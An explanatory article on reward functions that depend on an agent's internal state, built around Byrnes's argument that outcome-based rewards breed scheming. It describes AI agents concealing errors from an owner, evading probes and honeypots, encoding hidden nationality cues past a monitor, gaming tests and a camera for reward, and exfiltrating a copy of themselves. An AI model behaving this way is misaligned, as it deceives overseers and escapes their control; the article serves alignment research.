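# Reward functions that depend on what an agent is thinking

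## What a reward function takes as input

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings and acts, and a piece of code called the reward function returns a number for how well things went. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that whatever preceded high numbers becomes more likely. In nearly all published work, the reward function computes its number from things an observer could record, such as the score in a video game or the text of an answer. Some researchers have proposed, and a few have built, reward functions that also take the agent's internal state as input, so that the number depends partly on what the agent is planning, believing or imagining. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of brain-like AI, has developed the proposal furthest, and since 2025 researchers have tried partial versions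 of it on language models.

Suppose an AI assistant that keeps a small firm's accounts pays a supplier's invoice twice. It then has to send the owner a summary of the day, and it can report the second payment or leave it out.

### The parts of the agent

The assistant's policy is the rule that determines its next action, in this case what to write, based on its situation. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a long series of calculations with many adjustable numbers, and learning means adjusting those numbers. Learning does not change the reward function. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) write in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that the reward function determines the problem and the agent learns a policy that approximately solves it.

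Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation or plan. If the assistant can consider two drafts before it sends either, the value function ranks them. A value function therefore already scores thoughts, since a draft under consideration is a plan not yet carried out. This does not make the reward depend on thoughts, because the reward function supplies the numbers that the value function learns to forecast. The forecast can differ from the reward. *Reward Function Design* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of a person who stays away from an addictive drug. Taking the drug would produce a large reward in the brain, but the person avoids it because the plan of taking it scores badly.

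The world-model is the learned part of the agent that represents what the world is like and what an action would lead to. For example, it might represent that the owner only skims summaries on Fridays, or that next month's bank statement will list both payments.

When a neural network runs, each of its layers turns one list of numbers into another, and these intermediate numbers are its activations. Whatever the assistant represents about the invoice, the owner and its own next step sits somewhere in them, though no programmer decided where. A probe is a small classifier for detecting such content. To build one for concealment, researchers would collect many runs in which the assistant hides something and many in which it does not, record the activations $h$ in each, and fit a list of weights $w$ and a constant $c$ so that

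$$g(h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + c)$$

comes out near 1 on the runs with concealment and near 0 on the rest. The function $\sigma$ only squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Because the weighted sum is linear in $h$, this is a linear probe, the simplest and commonest sort.

### One more argument

A textbook reward function has the form

$$R(s, a, s').$$

In the example, $s$ is the state of the books and the inbox before the summary goes out, $a$ is the summary, and $s'$ is the state afterwards, the owner's reaction included. A thought-based reward has the form

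$$R(s, a, s', g(h)),$$

where $h$ is the agent's internal state and $g$ is the reader, the system that turns that state into a number. The plainest version subtracts a penalty from an ordinary reward $r$, with a weight $\lambda$:

$$R = r(s, a, s') - \lambda\, g(h).$$

Suppose two assistants send the same summary, which omits the second payment. One overlooked the duplicate, while the other noticed it and chose not to mention it. The owner is content with both summaries, so $r$ is 1 in both cases. No other choice of $r$ could separate the two cases that evening, because $s$, $a$ and $s'$ are the same in both. If the probe returns 0.05 for the first assistant and 0.9 for the second, then with $\lambda = 2$ the rewards are $1 - 2(0.05) = 0.9$ and $1 - 2(0.9) = -0.8$.

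The comparison can also be used to test any proposed reward. A reward is thought-based if it can change when everything an onlooker could record stays the same and only what is going on inside the agent being trained changes.

Reward can also come earlier. An ordinary reward function has nothing to score until the assistant acts, but $g(h)$ can be high while the assistant is still considering a draft that it later deletes. Byrnes describes this as getting a reward merely by thinking, and says that most of the AI literature has no counterpart to it. A drawback is that in a language model, the network that learns from the reward also produces $h$, so training can change $g(h)$ as well as the assistant's behavior.

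*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) names the two kinds. A "behaviorist" reward depends only on the agent's externally visible actions and the state of the world. A "non-behaviorist" reward also depends on what the agent is thinking. The names refer to behaviorism, the school of psychology that, in what Byrnes admits is a caricature, refused to discuss thoughts and feelings and studied only animals' visible behavior. Plainer names are outcome-based and thought-based.

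Byrnes classes almost every reward function in the literature as outcome-based, including those used for game-playing agents and language models. Programmers of game-playing agents specify a result, such as a win, and reward it. Developers of language models often use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a separate network, the reward model, learns from examples of good and bad behaviour and then scores the language model's answers. The reward model may be large and subtle, but its input is text that anyone could read. The distinction matters to Byrnes because he expects outcome-based rewards to turn capable agents into schemers, which pretend to cooperate while looking for chances to act against their overseers. He also thinks that human social drives depend on thoughts.

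Byrnes's definition puts almost no restrictions on the reader $g$. When a commenter on *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) asked what counts as an interpretability system, Byrnes answered that anything does if it takes in activations and outputs one or more numbers. A linear probe qualifies, and so would a team of researchers who stop the model after every forward pass (one run of the network from input to output), study the activations for a week and score them from 0 to 10 for scheming. He grants that training at that pace would take practically forever. He also grants that no sharp line divides a network with a probe attached from a network with an extra output of its own. Under this definition, a reward that uses a probe responding only to the word "invoice" is also thought-based, so calling a reward thought-based doesn't guarantee that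 $g$ measures what its builders had in mind.

### Rewards on beliefs

Byrnes (2026) points out in *The technical alignment problem* that standard formal treatments of reinforcement learning do not mention rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking. His example is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the usual model of an agent that cannot see the whole state of its world. The agent keeps a belief $b$, which assigns a probability to each state that might be the true one, and updates it by Bayes' rule as observations come in. However, the reward normally depends only on the true state and the action.

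An extension of the model does make room. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) credits it to Araya and colleagues in 2010. In this extension, the ρ-POMDP, the reward function takes the belief itself as input. *Measurement Simplification in rho-POMDP with Performance Guarantees* (2023) gives a general form, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$\rho(b, a) = R_B(b) + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim b}\,[\,r(x, a)\,].$$

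The second term is the ordinary reward, averaged over the states $x$ that the agent considers possible. The first term depends only on the belief, and designers commonly use it to reward the agent for becoming less uncertain. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 50% chance that the invoice went out twice, so its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1 bit. After it opens the ledger, that probability rises to 0.95 and the entropy drops to about 0.29 bits. A reward based on entropy credits the assistant for that drop immediately, before it has corrected or reported anything.

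The weight on the belief term in the reward has been tuned by hand for each task. In *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs*, Cooper and Velasquez (2026) prove that for certain classes of problem, minimizing expected free energy, a principle from neuroscience-inspired modelling, amounts to solving a ρ-POMDP with information gain as the belief term and fixes the weight on that term at 1.

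The ρ-POMDP shows that a reward can mathematically depend on internal state, and that such a reward is much easier to define when the state is labelled. The belief $b$ is an explicit table, and the programmer knows which entry stands for "paid twice". The activations of a neural network have no such labels, so somebody has to supply $g$.

### Curiosity

The clearest case in practice is the curiosity reward, which Byrnes cites as an example of a non-behaviorist reward in the literature. It rewards the agent for encountering things it fails to predict. Programmers use it where ordinary reward is so rare that an agent acting at random would almost never find any.

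A well-known version comes from Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*. Their agent has two subsystems, a policy and a reward generator. Inside the reward generator, an encoder $\phi$ condenses each screen of a video game into a short list of features. A forward model takes the present features and the action, and predicts the features of the next screen, $\hat\phi(s_{t+1})$. The game then shows the actual next screen, and the curiosity reward at time $t$ is the squared distance between prediction and fact:

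$$r^i_t = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\bigl\lVert \hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \bigr\rVert_2^2,$$

with $\eta$ a scaling factor. The policy learns to maximize this number plus whatever reward the game itself gives, which in most of their settings was little or nothing. With curiosity as its only reward, the agent got through a good part of the first level of *Super Mario Bros*.

The encoder is meant to stop the agent from getting stuck watching things it can't predict. An agent rewarded for raw prediction error would watch leaves in a breeze indefinitely, because it would never predict every pixel. The standard example in the literature is a television showing white noise. Pathak and colleagues therefore trained the encoder on a side task, predicting which action the agent took between two successive screens, which doesn't reward keeping features that neither affect the agent nor respond to it.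 An older remedy rewards learning progress, the rate at which prediction error falls, so the agent gets no reward for watching noise it can't get better at predicting. Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, describe this change as a shift from what surprises the agent to what the agent is coming to understand. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress.

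A curiosity reward passes the test for a thought-based reward because it can change while an onlooker's record stays the same. If the agent presses the same key on the same screen, with the same result, early in training and again much later, the second reward is smaller because the forward model has learned in the meantime. However, the policy in this design has its own network layers and chooses actions without using the forward model, so the prediction is the agent's thought only if the agent includes the reward generator. Pathak and colleagues do define the agent that way. The reward also reflects only the size of the prediction error, not what the agent expected, so the success of curiosity rewards is little evidence that anyone could reward an honest intention.

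Basing a reward on an agent's thoughts does not make the reward safer. Byrnes argues that a curiosity drive, for example, makes alignment harder, where alignment is the problem of giving an AI the motivations its designers intended. An agent that wants to satisfy its curiosity may do so at the expense of things people care about far more. He gives the example of an AI so interested in patterns in the digits of π that it covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them. He thinks that a powerful AI may need the drive early in its training and that programmers could probably switch it off later without loss. But they might have to find the right moment by trial and error, on systems that might by then be trying to deceive them.

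The same idea has since moved to language models. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, trained models on mathematics problems with a reward $r$ for correct final answers, and added a bonus for answers that the model itself found improbable. For a question $q$ and an answer $o$ of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), the raw bonus is the average negative log-probability that the model gave to its own tokens:

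$$B(q, o) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q).$$

Without a limit, such a bonus would reward the model for writing strange nonsense, so Dai and colleagues capped it at a fraction of the ordinary reward and reduced its weight as training went on. As a result, unfamiliar answers gain the most among correct ones, and confident answers lose the most among wrong ones. They also trained several copies of the value function's final layer on different samples of the data and rewarded the model when the copies disagreed. They report a gain of about three points on problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students.

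Both signals are thought-based by the test, since the same text can earn a different bonus once the model's probabilities change. Amayuelas and colleagues deny that the bonus for improbable answers should be called curiosity. In earlier work on curiosity, the agent predicts how its environment will respond. Here the surprise is about the model's own output, and it may have nothing to do with what the model knows about the world. The accounting assistant might find its own wording improbable and still be quite sure what the bank will do. The objection matters beyond terminology because a reward computed from the agent's internal state can still measure the wrong thing.

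### Intrinsic reward

Curiosity is usually classed as an intrinsic reward, but Singh and colleagues give good reason to distinguish intrinsic rewards from rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking. In the standard picture, rewards come from the environment. Singh and colleagues argue that for an animal this environment must include an internal part, since the signals that reinforce its behaviour all arise in its own brain. Food is a clear case of extrinsic reward, yet how rewarding it is depends on whether the animal is hungry. They conclude that no hard and fast computational feature separates intrinsic from extrinsic reward. The two differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour serves evolutionary success, which is a matter of degree.

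In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird forages in a grid of three dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, invisible until the bird reaches it, and each time the bird eats, a new worm appears at the end of another corridor. The researchers searched for the reward function that would lead the bird to eat the most worms. The candidates combined a reward for eating with a reward for novelty, $1 - 1/c$, where $c$ is the number of time steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The best combination put a weight of 0.147 on eating and 0.989 on novelty, and birds that learned from it ate about 409 worms on average in a lifetime of 10,000 steps. Birds that moved at random ate about 60, and birds rewarded only for eating got stuck and ate about one.

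Singh and colleagues call the novelty term a feature of the bird's internal environment. But an observer could compute $c$ exactly by recording where the bird went and when, without knowing what the bird expects or plans. So this reward is intrinsic and, by Byrnes's definition, outcome-based. A reward that depends on hunger is presumably outcome-based too, because hunger, though internal to the animal, is a state of the body rather than a plan or belief.

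### Borderline cases

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a developer can score that text. The accounting assistant, for example, might lose reward whenever its notes contain a plan to leave out the second payment. Byrnes classes a language model's text as behaviour, and by that standard the notes are another visible action, so the formula is still $R(s, a, s')$ with a longer $a$. A score on the notes does reach part of the process that leads to the answer, because the model uses them as working memory and conditions every later word on them. But the model can also work things out in its activations without writing them down, and the score doesn't cover that reasoning. If two assistants write the same harmless notes while one of them represents a plan to conceal the payment, both get the same reward.

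Rewarding intermediate steps instead of only the final result changes when the reward arrives, but doesn't determine what it depends on. A point for opening the ledger and another for comparing it with the invoice are both outcome-based rewards, and so are the marks a grader gives each line of a written proof. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a reward for intermediate reasoning steps that is higher when the model gave a low probability to the step it took, with a correction to keep a few extremely improbable tokens from dominating. This reward is thought-based, in the same thin sense as the bonus that Dai and colleagues used, because it depends on the model's own expectation about the step, which the text of the step does not reveal.

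A probe on a different model is the most misleading case. Suppose developers make a frozen copy of the assistant before training begins. During training, the assistant writes its summary, the copy processes the same text, and a probe reads the copy's activations. The reward is still outcome-based, because the text entirely determines the copy's activations. If the assistant's thinking changed but its words didn't, the reward would be the same. In this respect the frozen copy is like an ordinary reward model, which is also a neural network with its own activations.

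At the start of training the distinction has no practical effect, because the copy and the assistant have the same weights and so compute the same activations on the same text. With each update the assistant moves further from the copy, and the probe increasingly measures how the old model would represent words that the new model chose. A developer may prefer this arrangement because training cannot reshape a network that it never updates, but the reward formula no longer includes the agent's own internal state $h$.

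## Why reward thoughts rather than outcomes

The main argument for rewarding thoughts is that outcome-based rewards turn capable agents into schemers. Byrnes made this argument in 2025 in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*. It is about brain-like AGI, a hypothetical kind of artificial general intelligence that would learn the way he thinks the human brain does, with a world-model and a value function.

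### Lying and getting caught lying

Suppose the developers of the accounting assistant want it to be honest, so they try to deduct reward whenever it lies. They can do this only if the owner or a checking program discovers the lie. An undetected lie earns at least as much reward as the truth, and usually a little more, because it makes a bad day look like a good one. Since the penalty applies only when the assistant is caught, Byrnes expects the agent to end up wanting to avoid getting caught lying, but not to avoid lying itself.

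He argues that to learn a rule, an agent has to break it sometimes during training and lose reward for doing so. Overseers will miss some violations, especially borderline ones. The agent's experience then contains exceptions to "following the rules leads to more reward" but none to "following the rules leads to more reward unless nobody will notice". Learning pushes the value function towards an accurate forecast of reward, and so towards the second generalization.

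A small calculation shows the size of the effect. Let an honest summary be worth 0. Concealing the second payment gains 1, and costs 5 if someone notices. If the chance of notice is $p$, the expected reward is

$$E = 1 - 5p,$$

which is positive whenever $p$ is below 0.2. A careless assistant drops the payment from its summary but leaves both entries in a ledger that the owner opens every morning. The owner notices 90% of the time, and the expected reward is $1 - 4.5 = -3.5$. A careful assistant also relabels the second payment as a deposit on next month's order. Now the owner notices 5% of the time, and the expected reward is $1 - 0.25 = +0.75$. Honesty, at 0, beats carelessness and loses to care.

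A harsher penalty lowers the threshold but doesn't remove it. If the penalty for getting caught is 50, concealment raises the average reward only when the chance of notice is below 2%. The method that the owner notices 5% of the time now loses 1.5 on average, but one noticed 1% of the time gains 0.5.

The agent may look honest for a while. Suppose it has tried careless and careful concealment equally often, and its value function has a single entry for both. That entry settles near the average of the two results, −1.375, so the agent avoids all concealment. But this estimate is 2.125 too high for careless concealment and 2.125 too low for careful concealment. Once the world-model represents the difference between the two kinds, the value function can score them separately, provided the agent still conceals something occasionally.

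That proviso matters because an agent that never tries careful concealment never learns that it is rewarded. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, also from 2025, Byrnes uses the term "deliberate incomplete exploration" for agents holding back on purpose, as a person might avoid an addictive drug. An agent that already valued honesty might protect that value this way. Byrnes doubts that it would start early enough, since small unnoticed violations can happen by accident long before the agent understands how they are changing its motives.

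The same process can weaken a good motive without any decision to deceive. Suppose the assistant earns reward for telling the owner that a payment has cleared, and at first says so only when it is certain. Eventually it says so when it is 95% sure, then 90%, and still gets the same reward. Because the reward doesn't depend on what the assistant believes, the value function comes to depend on the statement alone.

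Byrnes then argues that small deceptions can lead to large ones. An agent might start by leaving out something barely worth mentioning, then write reports that nobody can follow, and eventually cover its tracks. He gave this argument less weight after comments from Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and conceded that it wasn't decisive. He also compares the agent to a child who gets a thrill from climbing a play structure and later says, sincerely, that he would like to go to outer space. Adults can easily keep the child out of space, but to prevent him from wanting to go, they would have had to keep him off every hill and tree.

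For an AI in a laboratory, the equivalent of outer space is secretly sending a copy of itself onto the internet, where the copy could gather money and power. The copy would help with nearly any goal. For example, an agent that wants to write an excellent scientific paper could use it to hire ghostwriters and run extra experiments. So the argument applies even to an agent that doesn't care about reward for its own sake. Byrnes admits that this part of the argument isn't conclusive, because reinforcement learning often fails to find the most rewarding policy. He also claims only that the agent would send out a copy if it were sure of getting away with it.

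### Adding a reader

Now suppose the penalty depends on a reader that examines the assistant's activations for a plan to conceal, and that it detects such a plan 95% of the time, however well the assistant has doctored the ledger. Both kinds of concealment then have an expected reward of $1 - 5(0.95) = -3.75$, so honesty has a much higher expected reward. Learning to hide the payment better no longer raises the reward, because the reader detects the plan to hide it.

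The result assumes that the detection rate stays at 95%. An assistant that can learn to disguise a ledger entry might also learn to represent its plans in a form that the reader misses, and if the detection rate falls below 20%, concealment becomes the better strategy again. Readers do sometimes fail under training. A commenter on Byrnes's article objected that "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" describes an imperfect thought-based reward equally well, if getting away with it includes faking the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and added that his pessimistic argument applies unchanged to some thought-based rewards, such as curiosity.

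False alarms matter as well. If the reader flags honest thoughts at a rate $f$ and dishonest ones at a rate $d$, honesty earns $-5f$ and concealment earns $1 - 5d$, so honesty wins only if

$$d - f > 0.2.$$

A reader that catches 95% of dishonest plans but also flags 80% of honest ones fails this condition, because honesty would earn −4 and concealment −3.75.

Byrnes has said that his explanation is incomplete. The scheming article does not explain how its argument breaks down for thought-based rewards, which he called its main unsatisfying aspect. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, published soon afterwards, he still had trouble saying what such rewards do differently and suspected that it was more than one thing. His case against outcome-based rewards is more fully worked out than his case for thought-based ones. He thinks that if developers use reinforcement learning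 at all, thought-based rewards are necessary for a safe agent of this kind, but not sufficient.

### Distant goals and present thoughts

The second motive concerns what the agent plans for. Many behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as acquiring resources, deceiving overseers and resisting shutdown, are useful steps towards almost any distant goal. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. It applies to an agent that judges plans by how the world will be after they are finished. Byrnes calls desires about that future state consequentialist. Non-consequentialist desires can depend on anything else, including what happens while the plan is under way.

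*Reward Function Design* illustrates the difference with a restaurant customer, borrowed from a 2017 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The customer pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap it back, and keeps repeating this. If he cares about which pizza he ends up eating, he is wasting money. But he may not care about pizza at all and simply enjoy making the waiter run to the kitchen, in which case his behaviour serves his preferences well.

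Byrnes sketches an AI agent that scores each plan on whether there will be lots of paperclips in the end and whether humans will remain in control. The second criterion can't be restated as a preference about the final state, because an agent that scored plans on whether humans end up in control could take control away from them now and hand it back much later.

A reward on present thoughts is one way to produce desires of the second kind. Byrnes's human example is pride, which he explains as a small reward for imagining, in the moment, how people we admire would react. Since the reward comes from what the person is doing and thinking right now, it gives no direct reason to make elaborate plans. Suppose the accounting assistant gets reward for intending, as it writes, to keep the owner informed. Taking over the firm's bank account would not help it hold that intention. But an assistant that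 has the goal of the owner being well informed at the end of the year could mislead him in March and still reach its goal by correcting everything in December.

The word "direct" matters here, because a thought-based reward can still give an agent a distant goal, though it need not. For example, the human drive behind pride also makes people want to impress a friend tomorrow, which is an ordinary consequentialist desire and can lead them to scheme about how to do it. Most reinforcement learning algorithms also add up reward over time, so a sufficiently clever agent might arrange its future to contain as many rewarded thoughts as possible.

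Another problem can arise when an agent has both kinds of desire. Byrnes thinks that an AGI without any desires about the future would be too ineffective to deserve the name. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* lists a possible failure in which the consequentialist desires squash the virtue-like ones in the long run. A commenter on the sculpting article explained how this could happen. Someone whose quickest way to work leads through a foul-smelling passage can put on a mask. Their dislike of the smell doesn't deter them from wearing the mask, because it only responds to smells. Similarly, an agent that finds dishonest thoughts unpleasant but has a large project to finish might look for a way to think them without the unpleasantness.

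### The Omega case

Byrnes's main illustration, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, combines the two motives. He imagines that Omega, an all-powerful being, visits him every day with a button. On the first day, pressing it puts a slightly annoying speck of dust in the eye of one intelligent alien, so far away that no signal could ever pass between the alien and Byrnes. In return, Omega permanently protects 100,000 people from HIV. Nobody will ever find out, and Byrnes presses the button. The offers get worse each day, and on the tenth day he refuses to destroy a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse.

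Byrnes compares this with an AGI in training with an outcome-based reward. It too begins with minor, deniable violations that benefit it and that nobody notices, and then receives worse and worse opportunities. Byrnes expects the AGI to keep accepting them. In the earlier calculation's terms, he and the AGI both face $p = 0$, where a violation worth 1 has an expected reward of exactly 1. Why doesn't the first press of the button start Byrnes on the same path?

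He answers that pressing the button would be unpleasant for him. When he thinks of the aliens suffering, his brain's compassion drive produces a negative reward, which he compares to the pain of stubbing a toe. The reward depends on his thought about the aliens, so their distance makes no difference. On his account, this works because the brain updates its sense of who deserves compassion only when other people are physically present, so harming absent victims doesn't weaken that sense. By contrast, an outcome-based reward function that receives no information about the harm returns the same number as if the harm had not happened.

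How much the case proves depends on how people really behave. One commenter guessed that at least 1–5% of people would keep pressing the button, and thought that people ordinarily behave decently more because of police and their need for others' cooperation than because of compassion. Another pointed out that for most of history people felt little compassion for slaves they saw every day. Byrnes largely accepts this. He uses human kindness as an existence proof that some reward function can produce agents who decline a profitable and undetectable harm. He makes no claim about how many people would decline, and a minority is enough for his argument. The case does not show that engineers could build a similar drive into a machine, or that the human version would survive the temptations a very powerful AI would face.

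### Tests that catch violations

Developers can make misconduct more likely to be caught by staging fake opportunities for it, which security specialists call honeypots. Suppose a share $q$ of the assistant's apparent chances to hide a payment are tests that always detect concealment, and the owner notices careful concealment in 5% of the real ones. The overall chance of detection is then $q + 0.05(1 - q)$, which passes 0.2 once about 16% of the opportunities are fake. Above that share, even careful concealment loses reward on average, as long as the assistant can't tell the tests from real opportunities.

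Byrnes accepts that such tests can restrain an agent, but he disputes that they change what it wants. His example is a prisoner who has tried to escape several times and been caught and harshly punished each time. Then a riot leaves the guards dead and the front gate open, and a bus outside is about to take the other prisoners to a country that won't extradite them. If punishment had removed the man's wish to be free, he would stay in the empty prison and wait for the police, which nobody would expect.

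The prisoner learned which escape attempts fail. Byrnes thinks the AI would likewise form two concepts, one for breaking rules and getting away with it, which it likes, and one for breaking rules and getting caught, which it dislikes. A honeypot teaches it that a particular opportunity was an example of the second. He compares this to buying a lousy scone, after which the buyer still likes good scones but inspects the next one more closely. Byrnes still recommends honeypots as a sanity check, though he expects very powerful AIs to recognize them.

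The prisoner is an imperfect comparison, since he wanted freedom before anyone punished him. An AI at the start of training may have no settled wish to break rules, and early honeypots (staged temptations such as an unguarded server) might prevent one from forming. Byrnes would then have to rely on his claim that overseers can't catch everything. Much of the reward for deception would come from flattery and selective wording in ordinary work, which honeypots don't cover.

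### Simple rules

Some researchers hope that an agent will learn the desires its developers intend because those desires are simpler. Neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "follow the rules" seems simpler than "follow the rules except when nobody will notice". In *Alignment by Default* (2020), John Wentworth imagined a training process in which the desire developers intend is simpler than the one that fits every quirk of their data, so a little noise in the data could lead the agent to learn the simpler one.

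Byrnes replies that agents already learn exceptions when the exceptions help to predict reward. A game-playing agent such as DeepMind's MuZero can learn that touching the ghosts in *Pac-Man* is bad except when they have turned blue. A preference for simplicity can break a tie between two rules that predict reward equally well, but the two rules here do not predict it equally well. In the worked example, the coarse rule about concealment was wrong by 2.125 every time.

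Byrnes also questions whether the honest rule is the simpler one. An agent needs a model of what a person believes both to avoid misleading them and to avoid getting caught misleading them. He suspects that the agent would first learn to avoid getting caught, because the other person gets visibly annoyed as soon as they catch it. If so, stopping training early would not help, since the agent would have the wrong rule from the beginning. This is a guess about which rules are simple for neural networks to learn, and he offers no experiment to support it. Wentworth's account could still hold where overseers make few mistakes and those mistakes follow no pattern that an agent could learn.

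Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose are optimistic for a related reason. They argue that an AI that secretly plans to harm its developers uses part of its network for the plan. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, would repurpose that part for the task, so training would tend to remove secret plots. Byrnes points out that language models keep useless facts, such as the name of a road in a small Minnesota town, through billions of examples in which the fact doesn't matter. A plot that ran on every query would use more computation than a stored fact, but an agent doesn't need to rehearse its plot constantly. It only has to recognize the rare situation in which a violation would benefit it, much as a person can keep a secret wish for years. Pope and Belrose's argument is good against constant plotting but weaker against careful concealment, which raises the reward in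 the worked example, so gradient descent would strengthen the parts of the network responsible for it.

### Training on short horizons

A different remedy leaves the chance of notice alone and removes the benefit of the violation. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed training in which an agent never learns from the later consequences of its actions. Shah was the paper's senior author. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. An ordinary agent at step $i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximizes

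$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\Bigr],$$

where the sum covers all later rewards up to the final step $T$, and $\gamma$ discounts the more distant ones. A MONA agent maximizes only

$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval of an overseer, who judges in advance how useful the action will be. The agent can still learn to take steps whose benefits come much later, but only if the overseer can foresee those benefits. Farquhar and colleagues prove, within a formal model of incentives, that such an agent has a reason to influence the current state and rewards but not later ones. MONA's reward is still outcome-based.

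In the worked example, if the gain of 1 arrives at a later step than the act of concealment, a MONA agent never learns from it, so any chance of immediate disapproval makes concealment a losing choice. If the gain arrives in the same step, MONA doesn't change the incentive to conceal.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its code could easily pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

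The second setting is the closest to Byrnes's argument. The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant based on its rewrite. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision 100% of the time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70%. The ordinarily trained model almost never triggered the monitor, yet it scored higher than is possible without information about nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, it described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinarily trained model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's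 stayed the same.

This experiment shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can produce a hidden code that a monitor misses, but it doesn't show that the monitor's penalty caused the hiding. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's reward, so the monitor rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still encoded nationality in its tone without mentioning it. Farquhar and colleagues think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

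In the third setting, an agent on a simple grid pushes a box into a hole in view of a camera. The episode ends when the camera records a box going in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can earn reward for both boxes. Agents that learned from a long enough run of future rewards blocked the camera, but the MONA agent did not.

MONA has limits that its inventors acknowledge. It does not prevent violations that earn their reward within a single step, such as code that hard-codes the expected answers. Approval must also come from judging the plan without seeing its results. When the researchers based approval on letting a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task, the model learned to signal nationality to the frozen copy and the cheating returned. The method can also reduce performance. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts took for a blunder and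 later called brilliant. An agent restricted to plans that its overseers find promising would probably never learn to play that move. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems.

Byrnes rejects MONA mainly because he doesn't believe that this kind of training could produce an AI powerful enough to matter for the problem he is worried about. His lesser concern is that an agent trained only on short-term rewards might acquire long-term desires by accident, though neither objection shows that a MONA agent would scheme.

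In the comments, Shah argued that even ordinary outcome-based training assigns rewards for actions within some bounded period, $T$. Secret power-seeking should become attractive only if it brings reward within $T$, and at present $T$ is short. He thought Byrnes had grounds for "this might happen" but not for "this is doomed". Byrnes replied that for brain-like AGI no such $T$ links the length of training to the length of plans. He noted that people judge imagined consequences decades away, and that his ten-year-old has a thirty-year career plan. Another commenter expected $T$ to grow to a year or even ten, because many of the most valuable tasks take that long and are hard to split up. This disagreement is about the design of future systems, so experiments on present ones can't settle it.

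### Overseers that improve

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in 2022 that he was most optimistic about approaches in which the reward function gets smarter alongside the agent. Byrnes takes this to mean something like AI assistants that help people monitor the agent. He concedes that assistants about as capable as the agent might stop it from moving very far from small deceptions towards large ones. But he says they would miss some violations, so training would still teach the agent to avoid getting caught.

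Shah objected that the assistants only have to be good enough that the agent can't systematically exploit them, which he described as a high bar but much lower than perfection. He accused Byrnes of treating the hostile AI as flawless while assuming that every helpful AI has weaknesses. Byrnes had also argued in an early version that the assistants would be schemers. Shah replied that developers could start with a human who isn't scheming and use each trustworthy assistant to help oversee the next. Byrnes agreed that this answered what he had written and revised the passage, though he rejects the wider picture for other reasons.

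The worked example partly supports Shah, because overseers need to notice only 20% of concealments to remove the agent's incentive to conceal. But they must reach that rate for each method separately. An agent that can choose among a thousand methods will settle on the one overseers notice least, so an average detection rate of 60% would not prevent concealment if they noticed a single method only 5% of the time.

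Suppose the overseers succeed, and the assistant never meets a method of concealment that they notice less than 30% of the time. Concealment then always loses reward on average, with an expected reward of −3.5 at a 90% chance of notice, −1.5 at 50% and −0.5 at 30%. An assistant that has learned simply to dislike concealment will behave well from then on. But the three results also lie on a straight line that reaches +1 where the chance of notice is zero. An assistant that has learned this relationship between reward and the chance of notice will behave equally well in training, but will conceal the payment once it is sure nobody can find out. Better oversight doesn't by itself determine which of these the assistant learns. Byrnes's answer to Shah depends on this distinction, because Byrnes was asking what the agent would want if it were certain to escape notice. Shah's standard is enough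 for anyone who is content to prevent the agent from ever having that certainty.

### Where competence comes from

Companies have trained language models with human feedback for years, and the resulting models don't appear to have goals such as sending copies of themselves abroad to launch coups. Byrnes agrees but gives two reasons why this doesn't undermine his argument. First, reinforcement learning from human feedback assigns reward over short stretches, much as MONA does. Second, and more importantly, the models acquire most of their skill in pretraining, where they learn to predict enormous quantities of human text. The later training makes their answers more polite and relevant but somewhat less competent. Developers also limit how far this training can change the model. Byrnes expects that without this limit, the model would exploit flaws in the reward in a silly but harmless way,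 such as printing the word "bean" over and over.

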